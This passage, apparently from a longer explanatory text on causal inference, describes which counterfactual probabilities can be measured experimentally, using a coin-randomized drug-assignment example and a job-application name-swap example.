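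Experiments can also answer more third-level questions than one might expect. In 2025, Raghavan and Bareinboim worked out which counterfactual probabilities one could measure by physically taking samples. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) restates their condition. Roughly, one lists every variable the question depends on, each under the circumstances the question specifies for it. If the list contains two versions of the same variable for the same individual, nobody can take the sample.

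In the earlier example, where doctors judged at the bedside who should get a drug, the numbers imply that 42% of the patients who went without it would have recovered with it. Neither the hospital's records nor an ordinary trial would reveal this. But a researcher could ask each doctor to write down a decision and then toss a coin to determine what the patient gets. Among the patients whose doctors decided against the drug but who get it because of the coin, about 42% will recover. For each patient, the researcher needs to know only what the doctor decided and whether the patient recovered under the treatment the coin assigned.

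An experimenter can sometimes change the information that one part of a system receives without changing what the information is about. For example, a researcher could change the names on men's job applications to find out how an employer would have treated the same men if they had seemed to be women. The applicants stay as they are, and the employer makes one decision about each.

No experiment of either kind could settle the court case, because it requires comparing the patient's observed recovery without the treatment to the recovery the same patient would have had with it.
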